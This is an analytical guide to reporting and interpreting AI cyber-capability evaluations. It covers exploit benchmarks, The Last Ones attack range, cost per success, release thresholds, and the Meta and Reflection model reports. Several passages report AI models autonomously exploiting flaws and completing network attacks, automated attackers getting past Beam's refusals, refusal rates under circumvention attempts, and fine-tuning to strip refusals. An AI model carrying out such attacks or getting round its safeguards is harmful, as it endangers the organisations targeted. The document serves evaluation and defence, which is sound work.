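The joint assessment reports its US results as averages over "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them. An average of 20 full exploits could come from two models with 20 each, or from one with 38 and one with 2. In the second case, the strongest model would have produced nearly twice the average number of exploits, which matters because the strongest model determines what AI can do.

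Results for named models show such differences. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws when they combined two set-ups. Only one other model on the public scoreboard achieved it, on 2 flaws, using its developer's own scaffold. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, identifies that model as GPT-5.5. The average of the two results is 11.5, which is far from both. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the tests on its own models, but Lee and Brumley verified the results.

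An average also depends on which models are included. If two models exploit 25 and 15 flaws, their average is 20. Adding a third that exploits 5 lowers the average to 15, even though no model has become less capable. The average doesn't show whether the models exploit the same flaws, either. Two models that exploit 20 flaws each might together exploit as few as 20 or as many as 40, and an attacker could use both models.

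Leaving models unnamed also makes a result hard to date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after the joint assessment, so "the leading US models" soon referred to different models. Readers can see that the comparison is out of date only if they know which models AISI and CAISI tested.

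If a tester has to withhold the models' names, perhaps because a developer gave early access in confidence, labels such as "US model A" and "US model B" are still much better than an average. The tester should at least give the number of models, the range and the best result.

### The Last Ones, one row at a time

The public reports on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, give results that can be compared across several models. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. The table's last column gives the conclusion a reader might draw from each row alone.

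| Model | Mean steps | Completed attacks | Conclusion from this row alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | none reported | AI gets a third of the way and stops |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | AI gets halfway but can't finish |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, shortly before its weights were due) | 17 | 1 of 10 | AI can finish, but rarely does |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | AI finishes about a third of the time |
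| Leading US models in the July 2026 assessment (unnamed) | 28.5 on average | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | AI usually finishes |

Every conclusion in the last column is wrong because it uses "AI" instead of the model's name. The conclusions also contradict one another, but a reader can see this only when the rows are together.

The whole table instead shows that by July 2026, the strongest models completed this attack more often than not, and Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights, occasionally completed it. No model had completed it before April. On average, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier.

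The range has no defenders, and the table's title should make that clear, for example "Attacks on an undefended test network of about 20 machines, starting from inside".

Two reports on the same model can also give different counts. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, while a later AISI post gives three of ten. A table that includes GPT-5.5 should give the source and date of its count, or show both counts if the reason for the difference is unclear.

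### Results by difficulty tier

A table of models by difficulty tier shows roughly how difficult a task each model can complete, which a single average over all tasks can hide. Only 8 of the 70 narrow tasks that AISI used to compare open-weight and closed models are at expert level. A model that failed those 8 and completed the rest would score 89%, and a reader would probably not guess that it had failed every expert-level task.

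Each column should give the number of tasks in the tier, along with the token budget if it varies. In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI charted the two easier tiers with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the two harder ones with 50 million. AISI stated the budget under each chart, but merging the charts into one table would understate the drop from easier to harder tasks.

### Progress against tokens spent

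AISI's chart for The Last Ones plots completed steps against tokens spent. Unlike a final score, it shows whether a model was still making progress when the budget ran out, and it also shows where a model stalls. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model but stalled at step 11, so a chart that ended at step 7 would have made it look like the strongest model.

The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 1 million to 10 million tokens is the same as from 10 million to 100 million. A line that rises steadily therefore means that each tenfold increase in tokens brings the same amount of progress. A second scale in dollars would make the growing cost clearer, but each model would need its own scale because prices differ.

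Readers can easily mistake the end of a line for the limit of a model's ability. In the April chart, the lines for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 end at 10 million tokens because AISI did not run those models any further. The number of attempts can also change partway along a line. Claude Opus 4.5 made 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 of them continued to 100 million. If those 5 happened to be better than the rest, the average would jump at that point without any real progress. AISI marks the change with a vertical dashed line, and other testers should do the same.

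### Ability against release date

The joint assessment also plots cyber ability against release date for the strongest US and Chinese models, on CAISI's scale, where a difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of completing a task. The vertical distance between the two trend lines is the gap in ability, and the horizontal distance is that gap in months, which is more useful to someone planning defences.

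Neither distance shows what a model at a given height on the chart can do. Marking events, such as the first completion of The Last Ones, would give the scale some meaning. How the chart groups models also matters, because an attacker's access depends on whether a model is open-weight. Grouping by country shows this only as long as the strongest Chinese models are open and the strongest US models are closed.

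Release dates can be misleading too. Kimi K3's weights were due 11 days after its release, and closed models sometimes go to selected organisations months before the public gets them. Testers can plot each model's release date and mark the date of open access with a second symbol. Points based on much weaker evidence should also look different from the others. For example, Kimi K3's point rests on one benchmark.

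### Cost per success

The cost of the cheapest successful attempt is a poor guide to what an attack costs because it leaves out the failed attempts. In Lee and Brumley's results, GPT-5.5's one full exploit cost $17.80, but it came from a run of 123 attempts (three at each of 41 flaws) that used OpenAI's own software and cost about $10 each. With one reported success, the expected cost per success, counting all the attempts, was about $1,230.

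Mythos Preview cost far more per attempt than GPT-5.5, about $204 with the uniform scaffold. But it achieved full code execution on 18 flaws, and the median success rate on those was two attempts in three. Its cost per success was roughly $600 to $900, less than GPT-5.5's. The GPT-5.5 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single success and a different scaffold.

The average cost over many tasks can also be far from the cost of any one task. Mythos Preview succeeded in all three attempts on the flaw that GPT-5.5 exploited, at a median cost of $43.

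Some cost comparisons leave out failures by design. AISI compared Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models completed every time, and found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. This is a fair comparison for tasks that both models complete reliably, but it excludes every task on which the cheaper model would need several tries. Testers should also state the token prices they assumed. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that a success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token for both. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, a success would cost about two-thirds as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

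### Blank cells and footnotes

OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra compares six models, but its ExploitBench row has scores for only three and dashes for the rest. A hurried reader may mistake a dash for a zero, or assume that the best score in the row is the best of all six models. Writing "not tested" instead of a dash would prevent both mistakes.

On a newer set of 20 V8 flaws in the same table, GPT-6 Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a ratio of about seven to one. A footnote attributes Sol's low score to a limit of 300 turns and reports that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit the limit less often. Using that score, the ratio is closer to three to one. GPT-6 Astra is much stronger either way, but the 11.5% should have been in the table. The footnote adds that some of the flaws may not allow full code execution, so the highest possible score may be well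 below 100%.

According to another footnote, the scores for Claude Fable on a second exploit benchmark, ExploitGym, come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. Someone who copied that column would attribute the scores to a model that would refuse more requests from most users. The column heading should have been the name of the model OpenAI tested.

### Mean, median, best run and interval

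Suppose two models each make ten attempts at The Last Ones. Model A stops at step 17 every time. Model B completes all 32 steps three times and stops at step 10 or 11 in the other seven attempts. Both have a mean of 17 steps, so the mean alone does not show that Model B is more dangerous. Model B's median is 11 and its best run is 32.

The **mean** suits costs as well as partial progress, because multiplying the mean cost by the number of attempts gives the total cost. A mean number of steps should appear with the number of completed attacks. For example, Kimi K3's mean of 17 steps includes one attempt that reached step 32, so the other nine averaged about 15.

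The **median** describes a typical attempt and is less sensitive to extremes than the mean, so it suits measurements of how long an attack takes. It can also be calculated when some attempts run out of budget before finishing. If six of ten attempts finish, the tester can count the other four as longer than the rest and still find the median time to completion, but the mean is unknown. If only one in ten finishes, neither can be calculated.

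A model's **best run** shows what it can do but not how reliably, as TechInformed points out about Kimi K3's one completed attack. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%), counting the best of three attempts at each. Its median on those 18 flaws was two successes in three attempts, so its success rate over all attempts was between 23% and 36%. A best-run figure should always come with the number of attempts.

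Every success rate should have a confidence interval. For Kimi K3's one completion in ten, the 95% interval is about 2% to 40%. For the US model with seven in ten, it is about 40% to 89%. The intervals hardly overlap, so the US model is very likely more reliable, but they are too wide to support reporting it as "seven times as reliable". When a model has no successes, the interval's upper bound is more informative than a zero alone.

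The band on AISI's token chart shows the range from worst to best result, not a confidence interval. This range tends to widen as the number of attempts grows, while a confidence interval narrows. A chart's caption should state which one it shows.

### Relative and absolute claims

The joint assessment found that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". It also found that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A reader who sees only the first finding may conclude that there is nothing to worry about or, seeing only the second, that Kimi K3 is as dangerous as any model available.

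The first statement is relative, so it can stay true while a model's abilities change greatly. In November 2025, CAISI wrote that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, "still lags behind leading U.S. models", and eight months later it could say the same of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones, which no model from any developer had done before April 2026. The US models had also improved, so the comparison did not show how much Moonshot's models or the US models had progressed.

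A second evaluator, Irregular, found the same pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to complete a scenario on that benchmark. But it completed no challenges on FrontierCyber, which tests models on real products, and Irregular still considers the strongest closed models clearly ahead.

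Relative claims also become outdated quickly. The assessment calls GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model "as of June 2026", and the date was necessary because Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 a month later. A positive absolute claim, such as that Kimi K3 completed the attack once, remains true whatever later models do.

Claims that a model cannot do something need more care. "Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of 41 known V8 flaws in this set-up" is safer than "Kimi K3 cannot write browser exploits", because the test covered only one heavily protected program. Bugcrowd argues that models that stall on ExploitBench can probably carry out full attacks on less protected software, though the benchmark doesn't test this. Irregular's results give Bugcrowd's view some support in Kimi K3's case, since the model solved narrow tasks that involved browser exploitation and memory corruption.

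A good summary therefore contains one claim of each kind, with a date and the conditions of the test.

### Three headlines rewritten

The Decoder's headline "Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits" is accurate, but it only compares the models, so a reader can't tell whether Kimi K3 is harmless or merely second-best. A better version would be: "In July 2026 tests, Kimi K3 fully exploited none of 41 known browser flaws, against an average of 20 for leading US models, but completed one of ten attacks on an undefended network."

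The claim "GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests" was based on similar scores on expert-level narrow tasks and on The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 completed twice and Mythos three times. Failing to find a difference in these results is weaker evidence than showing that the models are equal. On ExploitBench, with the same scaffold, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 none. A more complete summary would be "GPT-5.5 and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview did about equally well on two UK tests, but Mythos Preview was far better at developing browser exploits."

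The Decoder ran the headline "New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations." "All" meant the two ranges that AISI had at the time, and "clear" could suggest that the model succeeded every time. The article gives the success rate on The Last Ones, but many people read only the headline. It could have been "Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview is first to complete both UK test networks, in six and three of ten attempts, with no defenders present."

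The rewritten sentences are longer, and an editor would want to shorten them. The model's name, the number of successes and attempts, and the lack of defenders should be cut last.

### What every report should state

The public results of ExploitBench come with a list of details for each entry, including the model's exact identifier, the scaffold's version, any coaching and the reason for a failure. A minimum list for any cyber evaluation would be:

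- **Models:** the developer, exact version and release date of each model, the date of the test, and any stronger model that the tester knew of but did not test.
- **Tasks:** the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks in each tier, and whether solutions were public before the models' training ended.
- **Target:** what access the model started with, what it knew about the flaw, and whether anyone or anything was defending the system.
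- **Set-up:** the scaffold, tools, internet access and any hints or coaching.
- **Budget:** the limit on tokens, turns or time, and how many attempts reached it.
- **Safeguards:** whether they were on or off for each model, and how many refusals remained.
- **Attempts:** how many the tester planned, completed, repeated and discarded.
- **Scoring:** what counts as a success, how partial credit works, and whether the score pools attempts or averages them.
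- **Results:** successes and attempts for each named model, with an interval, and "not tested" where there is no result.
- **Cost:** the total spent, including failed attempts, and the token prices used.
- **Claims:** one absolute and one relative statement, both dated and limited to the models and conditions in the test.

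## Using the results in release and defence decisions

Which results matter depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs that model's best result. A company planning its defences needs results for every model that attackers can get now or will get soon, whoever made it. A regulator may need both.

| Decision | Results needed | Costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
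| Can we release this model through our own service? | Its best tuned result, with a safety margin, and tests of its safeguards | Underestimating this model |
| Can we publish its weights? | The same, plus results for versions that other people could train from it | Finding out too late, when nobody can withdraw it |
| What should our network withstand? | The strongest model attackers can get, and the strongest closed model as a guide to the next few months | Relying on last year's models |
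| What rules should all developers follow? | All of the above, and the change over many releases | Judging each release by itself |

### Safety margins and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

A developer with a capability threshold should ask whether the model could plausibly be above it, and not just whether its measured score is.

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of long attacks, and a model completes 30 of 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%, or wider if the attempts cover only a few tasks. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers might accept an upper bound of 40%, because it can retest the model and restrict access later. A developer that wants to publish the weights should also allow for improvements other people could make to the model. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, the upper bound is 55%, so the same result would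 count as crossing the threshold.

OpenAI followed similar reasoning with GPT-6 Astra. Its framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

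On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. Without waiting for proof, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been public for only about a month and was rated "High", a lower level, so Sol's rating would have been a poor basis for planning Astra's release.

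OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also found and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones. This is strong evidence, but it covers only a few products, and the first condition refers to "many" systems. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement, and leaning towards the higher rating was reasonable. Constantin reports that AISI later concluded that its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models. Those results bear mainly on the second condition, although nobody was defending the network.

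Crossing the threshold delayed the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the safeguards the company relied on, including stronger refusals and automatic monitoring. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work.

The decision therefore depended on both capability and how well the safeguards worked. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent and refusals were the only protection, someone who tried eight times with Astra would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915<sup>8</sup>). OpenAI also uses other filters and can ban accounts, so the real chance should be lower.

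A model's refusals don't determine its capability rating. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer cyber requests than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, but it too reached only "High", according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

### The argument from comparable models

Developers of open-weight models often argue that a release adds little risk because other models can already do the same things. Spelled out, the argument is:

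1. The new model is no more capable than models that attackers can already get.
2. Attackers will keep their access to those models.
3. The tests cover what attackers could do with the new model, including after they modify it.
4. Attackers therefore gain little from the new model.
5. A release from which attackers gain little is acceptable.

The second premise is sound when the other models are open-weight, but much weaker when they are closed and their developers can restrict access.

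If the first three premises are true, the release does not raise the best result attackers can achieve. It may still make attacks cheaper. If an equally capable model costs a quarter as much to run, the expected cost per success falls to a quarter. The new model might also solve tasks the others fail, even if its total score is no higher.

A bigger problem is that the comparison group keeps changing. Suppose every developer compares its model with the best open-weight model at the time, and treats a lead of 50 points on CAISI's scale as "comparable". Such a lead raises the odds of completing a task by a third, which could easily go undetected in a test with only 41 tasks. After eight such releases, the best open-weight model would be 400 points stronger. Its success rate on a given task would have risen from 5% to 34%, even though no single release had seemed to add much. Also comparing every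 model with a fixed anchor would reveal the change.

The last premise is also doubtful when many developers rely on it. If ten developers release similar models, each can truthfully say that attackers would have had the other nine anyway. But if all ten had waited, attackers would have had to wait too. The argument can therefore be reasonable for one developer, who controls only one release, but a poor rule for a regulator, who can set conditions for every developer.

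The argument also sets no upper limit on how dangerous a released model can be. Once one developer has released a dangerous open-weight model, every later model of the same strength passes the comparison.

### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses this argument to support the release of Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model for programming. Meta compared it with three other open-weight models and gave each model ten attempts at every task. The table shows how many tasks each model completed at least once.

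| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 capture-the-flag challenges) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box (10 practice machines) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private exploit tasks (12) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Meta concluded that CWM was "comparable to or below" the other models and rated its cyber risk "moderate". The scores fit that description but are imprecise. For 10 successes in 40 challenges, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 41%. The zeros on Hack The Box can't show which of the four models is strongest.

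The results are direct evidence that CWM was far from Meta's own danger thresholds, one of which is breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. CWM took over none of the ten machines, even though Meta described the types of flaw in advance and supplied the answer whenever a model got stuck on a step. This supports the release better than the comparison with other developers' models does, because it doesn't depend on what those developers had released.

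The comparison group was also old by 11 May 2026, the date on the report. All three models came out in 2025, and the group did not include Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was available by that November. The group was probably reasonable for the original decision, because the three models were recent when Meta first published CWM's weights in September 2025. But a reader in May 2026 could easily have mistaken them for current models. Newer open-weight models were stronger, so updating the group would probably have made CWM look less risky, though its capabilities would have been the same.

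Meta's set-up may have understated the capability of all four models, because attempts lasted at most 15 minutes and the models had only two basic tools. In CAISI's earlier comparison, gpt-oss scored above 46.9% on Cybench, while Meta measured 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b with ten attempts per challenge. CAISI may have used a different selection of challenges, but the set-up probably explains much of the gap.

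Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals or improve its hacking. It assumed the attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for an open-weight model, because one expert can modify the model and share the result with everyone else. Meta acknowledges the gap and plans to test maliciously fine-tuned versions.

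Meta's least supported claim is that the low Cybench scores are evidence of "the current limitations of frontier LLMs". None of the four models was a frontier model, and GPT-5 had already scored 73.5% on Cybench in CAISI's comparison. CWM's results could justify releasing it, but they would have badly misled a defender who used them to judge what AI in general could do.

### Reflection's Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the offensive ability of the company's first open-weight model as "competent but clearly bounded". Reflection tested the model on 50 private challenges from Irregular. Ten were long attacks from CyScenarioBench, and 40 tested single skills. The model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge.

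Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It did not solve the single expert challenge. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50 challenges, and Beam trailed the leading open-weight models. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam averaged 43% to 60% on the different groups of narrow tasks and completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios.

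These results support only the conclusion that, in November 2026, Beam could help with many well-defined tasks but did not carry out long attacks by itself in the configurations tested. "Competent" is a fair description, but Reflection's claim that Beam "reliably" handles routine exploitation is harder to defend because the model failed more than a third of the easy challenges.

The scaffold is one reason to be cautious about the claim "clearly bounded". Reflection used its general-purpose scaffold, which it had not tuned for cyber work, and accepts that a better one could raise the scores materially. It argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too large for a better scaffold to change the overall conclusion. That may be right, but checking it would require rerunning the tests with a tuned scaffold.

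There is a larger gap in the evidence on modified versions of Beam. Irregular limited its conclusion to Beam "in its tested form", and neither cyber evaluation describes a version trained further for hacking. Reflection released the weights under a licence that permits modification, and it recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning. It also reports that Beam's general capabilities were still improving when its reinforcement learning ended, so further training might well improve the model. Reflection kept operational hacking material out of the training data, but someone else could train the model on it. The published scores don't show how much stronger the model would become.

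Beam's refusals would do little to stop a determined attacker either. The security company Gray Swan tested them with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few individual attempts at cyber requests worked, but the attacker eventually got past the refusals in most scenarios.

Beam's results also don't show what later models can do. Reflection is already training a larger open-weight model. Other models had passed Beam's limits before the report came out. Irregular had seen both GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight Kimi K3 complete CyScenarioBench scenarios. Reflection's statement that expert-level challenges "remain essentially out of reach" applies only to the models in its comparison, and one of those models did solve the only expert challenge.

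Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited", meaning the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection's top rating, "Critical", requires that a model contribute decisively to serious harm in a way that no already released open model could have. Under this definition, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might not be "Critical" if another developer had already released an equally capable open model. OpenAI's threshold doesn't have this problem because it is a fixed level of capability.

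### Comparison with similar models in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which may not include CWM or Beam, but its rules for relying on similar models are a useful standard. A developer can do a lighter assessment if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The main conditions are:

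- The reference model has been through the full risk assessment, or was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, and there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.
- The developer knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer foresees no new route to serious harm, and knows of no other difference that would increase the risk.

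This is stricter than showing that rivals have released something similar. It addresses the weakness in the fifth premise because it requires the reference model's own risks to be acceptable. A developer may struggle to meet the second condition with a rival's model, since having the weights doesn't reveal how the rival trained it.

The conditions do not fully prevent a gradual rise in capability. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, but these gains could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. Regulators could avoid this by keeping the same reference model for several years.

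### Official advice after Zero Energy

Defenders can't choose which model an attacker uses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, in response to them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Organisations may therefore need to reconsider risks they had accepted.

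The NCSC's first priority is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. It wants organisations to patch the rest within hours instead of days, monitor them for intrusions and replace old systems they can't patch. Much of this advice is familiar, but organisations now have less time to follow it.

The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. But it warned against reading the test result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It also expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only organisations that are watching for them and can respond in time.

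The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027, and defenders can plan for a date early in that year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match Astra between early January and early April 2027. AISI warned after the jumps of spring 2026 that the gap may not hold, but a company that gave itself until the end of 2027 to prepare would be taking a considerable risk.

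### Expiry dates and triggers for retesting

Beam solved 9 of 14 easy challenges in a particular configuration. That result will remain true, but a conclusion drawn from it, such as "attackers can't yet do this", can go out of date. Each conclusion should therefore be dated and have an expiry date and a list of events that would prompt an earlier review.

| Conclusion | Events that should prompt a review |
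|---|---|
| This model is below our threshold | A new scaffold, tool or fine-tuned version uses up the safety margin, or testers find a fault in the original test |
| Our safeguards are sufficient | Someone finds a reliable way round them, or the developer widens access |
| No AI can do this yet | Any model sets a record on the same kind of task |
| Most attackers can't do this yet | An open-weight model succeeds, a closed model's safeguards fail, or the cost per success falls below a stated amount |
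| Our network can withstand current attacks | A model completes a harder range, the network changes, or a similar organisation suffers an AI-assisted attack |

Three months is a sensible maximum for the third conclusion, because trend estimates have not been reliable for longer than that. The fourth should be reviewed within four months of a closed model first succeeding, which is the short end of AISI's estimated gap.

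Suppose a company had written in January 2026 that no AI could take over a small company network by itself. Claude Mythos Preview's success on the cyber range The Last Ones would have triggered a review in April, and Kimi K3's completion of the same range would have triggered another in July. If the company had reviewed the statement only once a year, it would have missed both results.

Triggers need to be paired with an expiry date, because test results often come out late. AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy almost three months after the model became public. Until then, no public result from that range would have triggered a review.

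Few companies can follow every new model, and frequent reviews are expensive. Small organisations can reasonably wait for official advice before acting, and prepare some steps in advance, such as a list of systems to disconnect. Developers have less excuse for infrequent reviews. The EU's Code calls on them to update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

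### Why capability is not the same as risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that capability scores are not enough to measure risk, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the models and how much damage they could do with them. In their case study of models assisting human hackers, the models complied with most requests but gave only moderately accurate answers. They judged the risk moderate because attackers would gain little in practice. That finding is dated now that models can carry out whole attacks, but the argument does not depend on it.

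Events in 2026 partly support the objection. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible surge in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found.

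A simple calculation shows how capability can rise without an increase in successful attacks. If attackers make A attempts, a share v of the targets is exposed, and an attempt on an exposed target succeeds with probability p, the expected number of break-ins is

A × v × p.

If attackers make 1,000 attempts, 20% of the targets are exposed, and 10% of attempts on exposed targets succeed, there would be 20 break-ins. If better models raise the success rate to 40% while faster patching cuts the exposed share to 5%, there would still be 20. Break-ins would rise only if patching didn't keep pace with capability.

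Faster patching is only one possible explanation for the lack of a visible rise. Attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, the best models may still be hard to misuse, or victims may not have noticed the attacks. These explanations imply very different futures, and no benchmark can distinguish between them.

Results across many models partly answer the objection. A score for the strongest model shows only that an attack is possible. Testing cheaper and open-weight models as well shows what the attack costs, who could get a capable enough model and roughly when, all of which affect adoption.

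To estimate the risk itself, researchers would also need evidence from outside the tests:

- **Attackers:** which models they use, how often, and whether AI lets them do things they could not do before. Developers' records of banned accounts and investigations of real incidents can help, though both miss attacks that nobody detects.
- **Exposure:** how many organisations run systems with the weaknesses that models can exploit, and how quickly they patch them.
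- **Response:** how often defenders detect AI-driven attacks and stop them in time.
- **Damage:** what attackers do after a successful break-in, and what it costs the victim.

Defenders can act before all of this evidence is available. Patching faster and disconnecting unnecessary systems are worthwhile even if AI-driven attacks grow slowly, because they also stop ordinary attackers. The case for more expensive measures, such as replacing a whole control system, depends more on the size of the risk, so the missing evidence matters most for those.
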